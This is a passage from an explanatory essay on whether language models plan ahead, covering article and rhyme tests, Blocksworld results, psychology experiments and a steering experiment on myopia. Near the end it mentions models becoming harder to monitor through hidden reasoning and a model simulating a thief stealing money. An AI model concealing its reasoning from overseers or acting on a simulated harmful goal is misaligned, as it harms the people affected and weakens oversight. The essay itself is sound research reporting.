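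The four-word sentence is a better test of looking ahead than the puzzle about functions, which requires a model to work through several calculations before it writes its first letter. GPT-4 might have tried to look ahead in that puzzle but been unable to finish the calculations in a single forward pass. In the four-word sentence, once the model has written "he", it only has to infer that writing "saw" next would leave no place for "broke". Gwern said GPT-3's text would be full of this kind of dead end if the model inferred nothing about later words. GPT-4 seems to have avoided such dead ends in ordinary prose but not in a puzzle, as we would expect if it had learned from human writing which words usually avoid them but couldn't check an unfamiliar case for itself.

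Even so, failing at a task doesn't show that a model never looks ahead. The author acknowledged that models may anticipate on some tasks and not others, and that these tasks may have been too different from the training text. A network could also represent "accountant" while choosing "an" and still be unable to unscramble a sentence, because unscrambling requires comparing different word orders rather than representing a single likely noun.

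GPT-4 did find the right expression when told to try several before answering. That is explicit planning, and many later models do it without being asked. The results therefore apply to GPT-3 and GPT-4 as they were in 2023, answering without written working, and are weak evidence of what models can do now.

### ChatGPT's rhymes

ChatGPT at first seemed to show much stronger evidence of planning than GPT-3. When OpenAI released it in November 2022, it could write long runs of perfectly rhymed verse, with rhymes beyond the usual ones from pop songs. Gwern, who had published a collection of GPT-3's poems, puns and parodies, was surprised because earlier versions had rhymed much less convincingly.

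After more testing, Gwern concluded that ChatGPT had memorised many rhyming pairs and had learned to stick to them. Nearly all its poems had four-line verses, regular rhythms and rhymes at the ends of lines, and it was hard to get it to write any other kind, even with instructions and examples. It did badly when Gwern didn't let it choose the words. It once gave six different explanations of a simple pun, all wrong.

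Two features of the model could explain this. GPT-3 and ChatGPT process text as tokens rather than letters or sounds, so they have to learn from examples that "true" rhymes with "you". ChatGPT was also trained further on people's ratings of its responses. Most people can quickly judge whether a poem rhymes but find unrhymed poetry harder to assess, so Gwern suspected that the raters had preferred rhymes. If so, the safest way to get a good rating was to write simple verse using rhymes the model had already learned.

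Another commenter tried ChatGPT on some unusual words and found that it rhymed many of them correctly but made a few strange mistakes. Gwern replied that this didn't test whether ChatGPT understood rhyme, because it could still choose any word it had memorized. A better test would be to pick two words and ask whether they rhyme, or to invent words that can't have been in the training text.

A model that has memorised a stock of rhymes could still be planning. If it knows that "you" rhymes with "true", it still has to write a line that leads up to "true". Gwern himself thought ChatGPT rhymed too well to be choosing a plausible word at the end of one line and then looking for a rhyme only at the last token of the next. He thought it was almost certainly planning somewhere, and probably more than the base model did.

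One commenter offered a different explanation for the improvement. The base model might already look ahead and find a few promising ways to continue the poem, but give them only slightly more probability than the alternatives, because real text usually goes some other way. Further training could then teach it to rely heavily on those continuations without planning any more than before. The commenter thought researchers could test this directly through OpenAI's interface, but Gwern doubted it, because the two explanations might be hard to tell apart from outputs. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one safe rhyme, its token probabilities no longer show which other rhymes it considered or when it settled on one. He suggested the comparison as a problem for researchers who study models' internal workings.

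### A controlled version of the article test

The article test is easier to improve. Gwern himself described a version in which a single arbitrary symbol at the start of the prompt determines whether the final noun begins with a vowel. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so ordinary word associations should affect the result much less.

For example, the prompt could be "Code 1 means elephant and code 2 means tiger. The code on the cage is 1. The animal in the cage is". Changing the code on the cage from 1 to 2 changes the correct article from "an" to "a". But a model might associate the digit 1 with "an", so the experiment should also swap the two animals in the first sentence and test both codes again. That makes four prompts, which differ only in one digit and the order of two nouns.

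For each prompt, the researcher would record the log-odds of "an",

$$s = \ln\frac{P(\text{an})}{P(\text{a})}.$$

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the values for codes 1 and 2 when code 1 means elephant, and $s'_1$ and $s'_2$ the values when code 1 means tiger. The quantity to look at is

$$D = (s_1 - s_2) - (s'_1 - s'_2).$$

If the model always predicts each article at its overall frequency, all four values of $s$ are equal and $D$ is 0. If it gives "an" a probability of 0.9 whenever the animal is an elephant and 0.1 whenever it is a tiger, each $s$ is about 2.2 or −2.2, and $D$ is about 8.8. A fixed preference for "an" after a particular digit, or after a particular order of nouns, cancels out in $D$.

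The test should use many pairs of nouns whose articles people agree on, which rules out "orangutan". The researcher should supply each article in turn and record the probabilities of the words that follow, to catch continuations such as "a large elephant". The researcher should also check that the model can name the animal in a sentence that needs no article. If it can't, a $D$ of 0 would show only that it couldn't interpret the code. Nobody can now run the test on GPT-3, but it would work on any base model whose token probabilities are available.

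A large $D$ would show that the model had combined the code with the list of animals before choosing the article, which Gwern's prompts could not show. It would not prove that the model had planned to write "elephant". The word is already in the prompt, and a network that had picked it out could raise the probability of "an" just because "an" often comes before "elephant". Replacing the two nouns with descriptions, such as "the largest land animal", would remove the word from the prompt, but the network might have learned a link between the description and the article instead.

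Planning and association would produce the same outputs. To tell them apart, researchers have to weaken the network's internal representation of "elephant" and see whether "an" becomes less likely, as Hanna and Ameisen later did with similar sentences in open models.

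## Planning problems set to GPT-3 and its successors

Automated planning, the branch of AI that builds programs to work out sequences of actions, supplied problems in which a computer can check every step of an answer. Poems and choices of article leave more room for dispute, because nobody can say for certain what a good poet or an average writer would have put next. The model writes its plan as text, so planning problems mainly test explicit planning. They also bear on latent planning when a model has to answer straight away, since its first action has to suit later ones it hasn't written yet.

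### What a planning problem is

A classical planning problem consists of a start state, a goal and a set of possible actions. A state is a set of facts, such as "the red block is on the table". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. If $s$ is the current state, an action $a$ is possible only if $s$ contains all its preconditions, and it leads to the new state

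$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a),$$

where $\text{del}(a)$ contains the facts that the action makes false and $\text{add}(a)$ those it makes true. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the last state contains every fact in the goal.

The best-known example is Blocksworld, which has some blocks, a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down there, unstack one from another block, or stack one on another. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. The preconditions for picking up a block are that the block is clear and on the table and that the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, which is no longer clear or on the table.

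Suppose the red block is on the blue block, and the blue and yellow blocks are on the table. The goal is to have blue on yellow and yellow on red. Here are two attempts:

| Step | Valid plan | Failed plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack red from blue | Unstack red from blue |
| 2 | Put down red | Put down red |
| 3 | Pick up yellow | Pick up blue |
| 4 | Stack yellow on red | Stack blue on yellow |
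| 5 | Pick up blue | Pick up yellow (impossible, because blue is on it) |
| 6 | Stack blue on yellow | |

The failed plan takes the two parts of the goal in the order the problem lists them. It achieves the first part at step 4, which makes the second impossible without undoing the first. A planner can avoid this by noticing at step 3 that blue will get in the way, or by following a general rule of building every tower from the bottom. A valid plan therefore doesn't prove that a model looked ahead, just as avoiding "orange" at the end of a line doesn't.

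### Household plans

The early results were encouraging. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 and Codex, a related OpenAI model for writing code, how to do household tasks such as getting a glass of milk. The prompt contained one example task and its plan, followed by the name of a new task. They tested 88 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home whose characters can perform 42 basic actions, including walking and opening things.

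Each plan was scored for correctness and executability. Ten people judged correctness by deciding whether the steps would complete the task. A plan was executable if the simulator could run it, which required each step to use an action and objects the simulator recognised and to have its preconditions met. For example, a plan to wander around the house is executable but won't produce a glass of milk. Taking the milk from the fridge may seem correct to a person, but the simulator can't run that step if the fridge is still closed.

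| Source of the plans | Correctness | Executability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 77.9% | 7.8% |
| Codex (12 billion parameters) | 64.9% | 18.1% |
| GPT-3 with translated steps | 66.1% | 73.1% |
| Codex with translated steps | 54.9% | 78.6% |
| People | 70.1% | 100% |

GPT-3's plans scored higher for correctness than people's, partly because the people had to choose from a fixed set of actions while GPT-3 could generate any text. Huang and colleagues also found that human judges sometimes marked GPT-2's plans correct even though they left out obvious steps, as GPT-2's plans often did.

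The low executability score makes GPT-3 look worse at planning than it was, because the simulator rejected steps over their wording. It rejected "open TV", for example, because the proper instruction was "switch on TV". To correct for this, Huang and colleagues used a second language model to match each step to the closest of 47,522 allowed steps. They added the matched step to the prompt, so that GPT-3 continued from an action the simulator would recognise, and they chose an example task similar to the new one. Executability rose to 73%, partly because of the matching and the better example, but correctness fell to 66%.

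Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that many positive results like this show only knowledge of what actions do and of the usual recipes. Planning also requires assembling these into a plan whose parts don't interfere with each other. His argument seems right about most of these household tasks. People fetch milk in much the same order everywhere, and GPT-3's training data included many descriptions of them doing it. Few such tasks have a step like step 3 of the blocks problem, where the obvious action ruins the rest of the plan.

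### GPT-3 in Blocksworld

Kambhampati's group began testing GPT-3 on Blocksworld in the summer of 2022. The prompt explained the rules in plain English, gave one solved problem and set a new one. A program then converted the model's answer into formal actions and checked whether they worked. The problems had at most five blocks, and most could be solved in eight actions or fewer.

*Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) reported that the original GPT-3, trained only to predict the next token, solved 3 of 500 problems. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, solved 25 of 500, and BLOOM, an openly available model about the same size as GPT-3, solved 1 of 200. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger test, in which GPT-3 solved 6 of 600 problems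 (1%), InstructGPT 41 of 600 (6.8%) and BLOOM 4 of 250 (1.6%). The often-repeated finding that only about 3% of language models' plans ran without error and reached the goal comes from this larger test and is an average over the three models.

The group also asked 50 people to solve one problem each. Of these, 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. People could think before writing, whereas GPT-3 had to begin its answer at once, so the gap between their results doesn't reflect planning ability alone.

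In one problem GPT-3 solved, the yellow block was on the orange one, and the goal was to have orange on red. GPT-3 unstacked yellow, put it down, picked up orange and stacked it on red. The example in the prompt had the same four actions in the same order, so GPT-3 needed only to change the colours.

In another problem, seven blocks were on the table and the goal was to build them into one tower. The prompt listed six pairs of blocks, beginning with red on blue and blue on silver. GPT-3 stacked red on blue and then tried to pick up blue, which had red on top. It went through all six pairs in the order the prompt listed them. The example plan had built its tower from the bottom, but GPT-3 copied only its alternation of "pick up" and "stack". We would expect this from surface pattern matching.

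Valmeekam and colleagues took problems that InstructGPT had solved and replaced the example plan in the prompt with a different one, and InstructGPT's accuracy fell sharply. GPT-3 succeeded 77% of the time when the new problem was the example problem with the parts of its goal reordered, so that the model only had to repeat the example plan. Training GPT-3 further on 1,000 solved problems raised its score on new ones to only 16%.

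### Renaming the actions

If a model solves these problems by recalling similar text about blocks, it should struggle when a problem no longer mentions them. Kambhampati's group made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions and facts with unrelated words, so "pick up" might become "attack". Another version uses random strings of letters and numbers. The preconditions and effects stay the same, so any valid plan for the original problem is still valid after the same replacements. An ordinary planning program relies only on the preconditions and effects, so the new names don't make the problem harder for it.

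InstructGPT solved 41 of the 600 original problems, but only 7 with misleading words and 5 with random strings. GPT-3 solved 6, 0 and 1 respectively, too few for the drop to mean much. The drop is much clearer in later models. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave several models the problems without an example plan. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the original problems but only 1 of 600 with misleading names. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus fell from 59% to zero, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 63% to just under 1%.

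Kambhampati attributes the drop to "approximate retrieval", in which a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from similar text it has seen. Renaming makes the useful text harder to find. The size of the drop supports him, since the performance of a model that worked out its plans only from the stated preconditions and effects would have fallen much less.

The drop shows that the names mattered, but it doesn't show that the models did no planning. Familiar words can help a planner keep track of a problem, and a person who had to "attack" a block to lift it would probably make more mistakes too. The study with 50 people used only the ordinary names, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done with the unfamiliar ones.

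Valmeekam and colleagues had a good answer to part of this objection. Because language models are good at translation, the researchers added a key to the prompt that showed how to turn the strange names back into the ordinary ones. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems. But unless GPT-4 wrote out the translation first, it had to translate and plan at the same time, which may have been why it did poorly.

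Scores also depended on the prompt. Leaving out the example plan raised Llama's score on ordinary Blocksworld from 47% to 63% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 23% to 40%, but lowered the score of Google's Gemini 1 Pro from 11% to less than 1%. A low score with one prompt can therefore understate a model's ability. But without the key, none of these models reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld with either prompt, so a poor prompt is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two versions.

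### The constant-time argument

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) also gave a theoretical reason to expect failure. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, they wrote that a system taking constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Reasoning takes longer on hard problems than on easy ones, but a forward pass goes through the same number of layers for every question.

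Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. A program that searches for a proof will eventually find one if it exists, but may otherwise run for ever. A language model will say "yes" or "no" as quickly as it would answer any other question. But any system that always answers within a time limit must get some of these questions wrong, including a conventional planning program with a limit of 30 minutes, so the example doesn't show a weakness particular to language models.

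A narrower version of the argument has better support. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied a mathematical model of the transformer, the type of network that GPT-3 uses. If a transformer has to answer immediately after reading a question, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when the number of components grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Such circuits probably cannot decide, for maps of every size, whether a route along one-way streets leads from one place to another.

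The word "probably" is necessary because the result depends on TC⁰ being smaller than certain other classes. Almost everyone in the field believes it is, but in August 2026 it was still an open question whether TC⁰ differs even from P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*).

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't explain why GPT-3 failed on problems with four or five blocks. The limit applies as problems grow without bound, and a fixed amount of computation can be enough for small ones. For example, a circuit of fixed depth can add any two 64-bit numbers correctly, and its constant running time would be an odd reason to deny that its method is principled.

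A plan also takes many forward passes to write. GPT-3's four-action solution above contains 31 words, so the model ran at least 31 times and could use the earlier actions each time. An easy way to solve any Blocksworld problem is to put all the blocks on the table and then build each tower from the bottom, although this often gives a longer plan than necessary. The next action then depends only on the goal and on where the blocks are now. To find out where a block is, the network must look up the last action that moved it, which attention is well suited to doing. GPT-3 either hadn't learned this method or didn't apply it, and neither failure follows from taking constant time per token.

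### What written reasoning changes

The constant-time argument is much weaker if the model can write down its working before it answers. Each extra token adds another forward pass, and the model can read intermediate results back from the text. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, with a slight change to the usual architecture, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine if the number of extra tokens grows in proportion to the question's length. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

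These theorems describe what a network could do with the right parameters, not whether training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting such results to real trained models a central challenge. Kambhampati and colleagues had found that asking models to reason step by step did little to improve their plans. They also objected in advance to this reply, arguing that adding steps to the prompt or the training changes the original task. That objection is fair when a person supplies the steps for a particular kind of problem, but much less so when a model writes its own.

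In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random names. Earlier models had scored close to zero on both renamed versions.

It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps. When given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised only 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. Running 100 problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. A conventional planning program solved every problem in the original set, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

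As a result, Kambhampati's group, which had called earlier language models approximate retrievers, now called o1 an approximate reasoner. The group's *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) adds that o1 can adjust how much computation it uses to suit the question, so the constant-time objection no longer applies to models of this kind. However, their success shows explicit planning, even when the company hides the written reasoning from users.

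### Language models against planning programs

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new, much harder problems in eight areas, including Blocksworld, lifts, delivery trucks and planetary rovers. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. Each language model had one attempt at each problem and no access to other software. The planning programs had 30 minutes per problem on an ordinary processor.

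| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary problems than Scorpion Maidu, which won its category of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Their relative performance varied widely between areas. For example, Gemini solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of the 45 about planetary rovers, compared with 31. Gemini needed far more computing power than the planning programs, which ran on a single processor core.

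Renaming has had less effect on each newer model. GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed problems, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer than it had with the original names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. In its written reasoning, Gemini regularly recognised the underlying problem in four of the eight areas even when every name was a random string, so familiarity might still have helped it by letting it recall a known method.

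The scores don't support recall as the main explanation. Gemini's total fell from 104 to 97 in the four areas it recognised, and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised. If its plans had depended mainly on recognition, the 141 should have fallen much further. Approximate retrieval reasonably explained InstructGPT's plans in 2022, but it doesn't explain Gemini's well.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then examined whether such models find the shortest plan or just any plan that works. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems with up to 220 goal blocks, each buried in its own tower. The model had to dig them out and stack them in a given order. If $T$ is the set of goal blocks and $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of block $b$, the shortest plan has

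$$C = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,d(b) + 2(|T| - 1)$$

actions. It takes two actions to move each covering block to the table and two to put each goal block in place, except for the bottom one, which is already on the table. For three goal blocks with five, two and three blocks on top of them, that comes to 24.

Gemini found plans of the shortest possible length for problems with more than 100 goal blocks, whereas LAMA had trouble at about 25. The researchers also rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or stacking. Gemini still found the shortest plans, but failed occasionally from about 90 goal blocks and consistently after 150.

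This is impressive, but the problems don't require much search. They can all be solved by uncovering each goal block in turn and adding it to the tower, which a short program could do perfectly. LAMA, as a general planner, has to search through possible combinations. Bohnet and colleagues describe the model's successful plans as always optimal, but elsewhere report that it solved about 58% of these problems and only 21% of them optimally, which is hard to reconcile.

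A harder variant put two goal blocks in each tower, so that digging out one could affect the other. Gemini solved about as many problems as before, but only 10% of them optimally, and its plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. It seems to have relied on a good procedure that became inefficient when parts of the problem interacted. Gemini's written reasoning showed signs that it was simulating the moves one by one, but the researchers left open whether it also represented the arrangement of the towers internally.

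*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested the effect of written reasoning more directly, by switching it off while models solved mazes shown as pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 15% of the mazes without written reasoning and 92% with a small amount. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 4% either way, so written reasoning doesn't help every model. Some of the difficulty may lie in reading the images.

Scores achieved without written reasoning are the most comparable to GPT-3's, and they are improving too. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Such a model has to compute its answer within its forward passes, either by latent planning or by applying a learned rule, such as building every tower from the bottom.

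## Tests for multi-step decisions and goals

In Blocksworld, the prompt states every rule in advance. Psychologists often use tests in which people instead learn by trial and error, and the pattern of their choices shows how they decide. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave several such experiments to the largest GPT-3 model as text.

The researchers began with 12 short puzzles, many of them famous. GPT-3 answered six correctly and made typical human mistakes on the rest. But it had probably seen some of the puzzles in training, and small changes to a puzzle could make it answer wrongly. In one puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, but when the same cards were listed as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K.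 The researchers therefore relied more on experiments that a program generates anew each time, so that the exact problems can't have been in the training text.

### The two-step task

In each round of the two-step task, the player chooses a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet with probability 0.7 and the other planet with probability 0.3. The player then trades with one of two aliens there and gets either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slightly between rounds, so the player has to keep learning.

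Suppose the player takes the ship to X, lands on Y instead and finds treasure. A model-free learner, which repeats whatever led to a reward, will tend to take the ship to X again. A model-based learner keeps track of where each ship usually goes, so it will tend to switch to the ship to Y. If $V_X$ and $V_Y$ are its estimates of the chance of finding treasure on each planet, the two ships are worth

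$$Q_X = 0.7V_X + 0.3V_Y, \qquad Q_Y = 0.3V_X + 0.7V_Y .$$

If the treasure raises $V_Y$ by 0.1, the ship to X gains 0.03 in value and the ship to Y gains 0.07. The two kinds of learner therefore respond differently after a rare landing:

| Landing | Result | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Treasure | Repeats more | Repeats more |
| Usual | Junk | Repeats less | Repeats less |
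| Rare | Treasure | Repeats more | Repeats less |
| Rare | Junk | Repeats less | Repeats more |

Binz and Schulz ran the task 200 times with 20 rounds in each run, giving 3,800 choices that followed an earlier round. GPT-3 was less likely to take the same ship again if a rare landing had led to treasure (p < 0.001), and more likely to take it again if a rare landing had led to junk (p = 0.023). Both results match the model-based pattern, whereas people usually show a mixture of model-based and model-free patterns.

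The researchers then changed the story to one about a musician who travels between mountains on a magic carpet and performs for genies. The first effect appeared again (p < 0.001), but the second was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.30).

Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 had used a deliberate, model-based approach, but a much simpler rule could produce the same pattern. Each ship is identified by the planet it is meant to reach, so a model could name the planet it had just visited if it found treasure there, and the other planet if it found junk, whichever ship it had taken. It could follow this rule without knowing how often the ships went astray.

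A version of the task in which the ship to X usually landed on Y could distinguish between these explanations. After finding treasure on Y, a model-based learner would take the ship to X, while a model using the simple rule would still choose the ship to Y. Without such a test, the two-step result is only weak evidence that GPT-3 considered where its choices would lead.

### Exploration and causes

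Another experiment tested more directly whether GPT-3 took later choices into account. The player chooses repeatedly between two options that pay varying amounts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, after which the player has either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar option is more useful with six choices left, because the player can apply what they learn to later choices. People try the less familiar option more often when they have more choices left, but GPT-3 showed no sign of doing so (p = 0.58).

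GPT-3 did better than people overall, with an average regret of 2.72 compared with their 3.24. Regret is the gap between the expected reward of the best option and that of the option chosen. GPT-3 did well by making good use of the rewards it had already seen, so a high score on a series of decisions doesn't show that a model is planning ahead.

GPT-3 also failed a test of cause and effect, a skill that planners need to predict what their own actions will change. The prompt gave 20 observations of three substances, A, B and C, in wine casks. In one version, GPT-3 was told that A causes both B and C. Finding B in a cask then suggests that A is there, and therefore C too, but adding B to a cask doesn't change how likely C is. In the other version, B causes A, which causes C, so C should be equally likely whether someone finds B or adds it.

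GPT-3 made the same predictions in both versions. Some were correct for the first version, but Binz and Schulz thought this was probably accidental, since GPT-3 hadn't used the prompt's description of the causes. It may have learned a model of the spaceships in the two-step task, but it couldn't use this equally simple causal model even when the prompt described it.

### Changing the route

A goal-directed agent must also change its actions when the way to reach an outcome changes. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested this with experiments adapted from psychology. A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places or other things are connected, which a person or animal can use to find a new route.

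In their simplest prompt, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which contains $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which contains $50. The best first choice is therefore room 2.

The researchers then changed the problem. In one version, room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5, so room 1 becomes the best choice. In another, the connections stay the same but room 5 contains $100, which also makes room 1 best. A model that had only memorised that room 2 pays more would get both wrong.

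They tested eight models, including davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 with further training, on 15 kinds of task and six maps, some of them dense clusters of connected places. The prompts described the maps as rooms, social ties or related objects. The researchers collected 30 answers to each prompt from the OpenAI models at each of three settings for randomness, but only one from the others. These are some of the average scores, with 1 as the maximum:

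| Task | davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a goal one step away | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Find a goal two steps away | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Find a goal three steps away | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Adapt to changed rewards | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Adapt to changed connections | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Davinci-003 did much better at three steps than at two, which would be odd for a planner. Its score of 0.49 for changed connections is about what it would get by choosing between the two rooms at random. The sample prompts are also easier than they look, because the best choice changes from room 2 to room 1 in both, so a model that always switched when it was given new information would pass. The test should include some changes that leave the best choice the same.

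Momennejad and colleagues found that models made three characteristic errors on maps with dense clusters: they invented connections, took unnecessarily long routes, and went round in loops. More than a fifth of GPT-4's four-step plans used an invented connection. In one task, GPT-4 had to find the shortest path to a place in a neighbouring cluster. It failed all 30 times at the least random setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the others.

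The models could often list all the connections correctly when asked, so they had the information but failed to combine it into a route. The researchers suggested that the models did better on simple maps because the prompt had already described each whole route, leaving only one change to make. Scores were lower on a branching map of 7 places than on a map of 12 places in parallel lines, which fits this explanation. The study has no human results for the same prompts, so it doesn't show how hard people would find them.

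### The steering experiment

The models in both studies had no reason to accept a worse prediction now to improve later ones. In 2022, Murphy and Kinniment tested whether models were non-myopic by looking for this trade-off, which they expected to find in models trained on whole responses.

A simplified version of their prompt asked the model to choose at random between two answers. Answer A was a string of abuse and conspiracy theories, and answer B was "Hi, I am here to help". The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A and B as the next token. The letters themselves are harmless, so the researchers reasoned that a model that favoured B must be anticipating the text that would follow.

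They used 1,088 prompts of this kind, with the two answers in different orders, and 1,122 control prompts in which both answers were abusive or both were helpful. At all four sizes, the original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference on average. The corresponding InstructGPT models, all except the second largest, Curie, clearly steered away from the abusive answer. The control prompts produced only a slight preference for one letter, so position doesn't explain the result.

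Murphy and Kinniment later realised that a model could do this without anticipating anything. The letter A appears next to abuse in the prompt, so the model might have learned to avoid words associated with abusive text. They also warned that their error bars were probably too narrow, because they made all the prompts by putting about 32 pairs of answers into about 25 templates.

They planned a second experiment to separate the two explanations. Some prompts would require only a letter, while others would include an instruction to repeat the whole statement, for example after a coin toss. A model that anticipates writing the abuse should avoid A more strongly when it expects to repeat the statement, whereas a simple association with the letter should have about the same effect in both cases. But the longer instructions could themselves strengthen the association, so even a positive result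 would need careful controls.

### When influencing later text pays

Murphy and Kinniment expected a difference between the two kinds of model because of how OpenAI had trained them. Next-token training gives a model no reward for steering. Suppose A and B are equally common at some point in the training text, and the text after A has a total loss of 5 nats while the text after B has a loss of only 1. If the model gives A a probability of $q$, its expected loss is

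$$L(q) = -\tfrac12\ln q - \tfrac12\ln(1-q) + \tfrac12(5) + \tfrac12(1).$$

Only the first two terms depend on $q$, and their sum is lowest when $q$ is one half. Favouring B would increase the loss on the letter without making the rest easier, because the harder text still follows half the time.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text that training then scores. If responses that begin with A score 0 and those that begin with B score 1, the expected score is $1-q$. Training lowers $q$, even though there is nothing wrong with the letter A. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the adjustment after a response $y$ is proportional to

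$$R(y)\sum_t \nabla \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $R(y)$ is the score for the whole response and $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to each token. The score multiplies the adjustment for every token, including the first.

The InstructGPT models in the steering experiment were an intermediate case. Murphy and Kinniment had thought that OpenAI used reinforcement learning on human ratings, but the company later explained that it had trained most of these models to imitate answers written by people and the model responses that people rated most highly. This is still imitation of fixed text, but the ratings determine which text the model is trained on. If responses that began with A rarely received top ratings, the model would learn to avoid A, and it could do so without representing the abuse that would have followed.

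Reinforcement learning can also produce habits, so this training alone doesn't show that a model pursues goals. One commenter on the steering experiment argued that the training mostly finds predictions the model already makes about later text and uses them to earn a higher score. On that view, reinforcement learning makes steering more likely but may not add any new ability to look ahead.

### A character's goals

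Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised another problem with the experiment. An ordinary language model would also avoid the abusive answer if the prompt described a conversation with an AI that never says anything offensive, because it would correctly predict that such an AI wouldn't choose A. Murphy agreed and said this would be consistent with myopia.

Christiano then imagined two more models, one trained to imitate the prompted model without the prompt and another trained by reinforcement learning to avoid offensive remarks. He expected all three to behave the same way and thought that either all or none of them should count as myopic. Murphy replied that the prompt explained only the prompted model's behaviour, and that training on whole responses made non-myopia a more likely explanation for the other two. Even if Murphy was right, the evidence for non-myopia would come from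 how the models were trained, since their outputs would be the same.

In Christiano's first case, the goal of avoiding offence belongs to a character the model is simulating. The goal of collecting treasure in the two-step task may also belong to a character, since the prompt put GPT-3 in the position of someone collecting it. GPT-3 may have chosen spaceships as that person would, seeking treasure only because the story set that goal.

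In another experiment, Binz and Schulz presented a choice between two options as an investment decision instead of a casino game. With one version of the prompt, this change did make GPT-3 favour the option it had already seen more often. They suggested that GPT-3 had become more cautious because investments involve higher stakes, but it may equally have been imitating a cautious investor. They also asked whether psychologists should treat GPT-3 as one participant or many, since it is a single model trained to imitate text by many people.

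Researchers could distinguish a character's goal from the model's own by changing only what the character wants. For example, they could tell the model that the space traveller collects junk and has no use for treasure. If the model then goes to the junk, the goal belonged to the character. If it keeps collecting treasure both as this traveller and as a monk who has given up wealth, the character doesn't explain its choices.

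A model acting out of habit might still seek treasure, because most stories treat treasure as something to collect. The researchers would also have to block the usual route, for example by changing where the ships land. If the model still reached the treasure, the goal would probably be its own. The published experiments on GPT-3 don't combine these two changes.

InstructGPT's avoidance of abuse is a slightly better candidate for a goal of the model's own, since the prompt asked for a random choice and described no polite character. But training may have taught the model to simulate a polite assistant by default. If it simulated the same assistant in response to every prompt, the distinction between its own goals and simulated ones would matter much less in practice. Simulated goals can also have real effects, since a model that controls a bank account while simulating a thief could steal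 real money.

### How much effort models make

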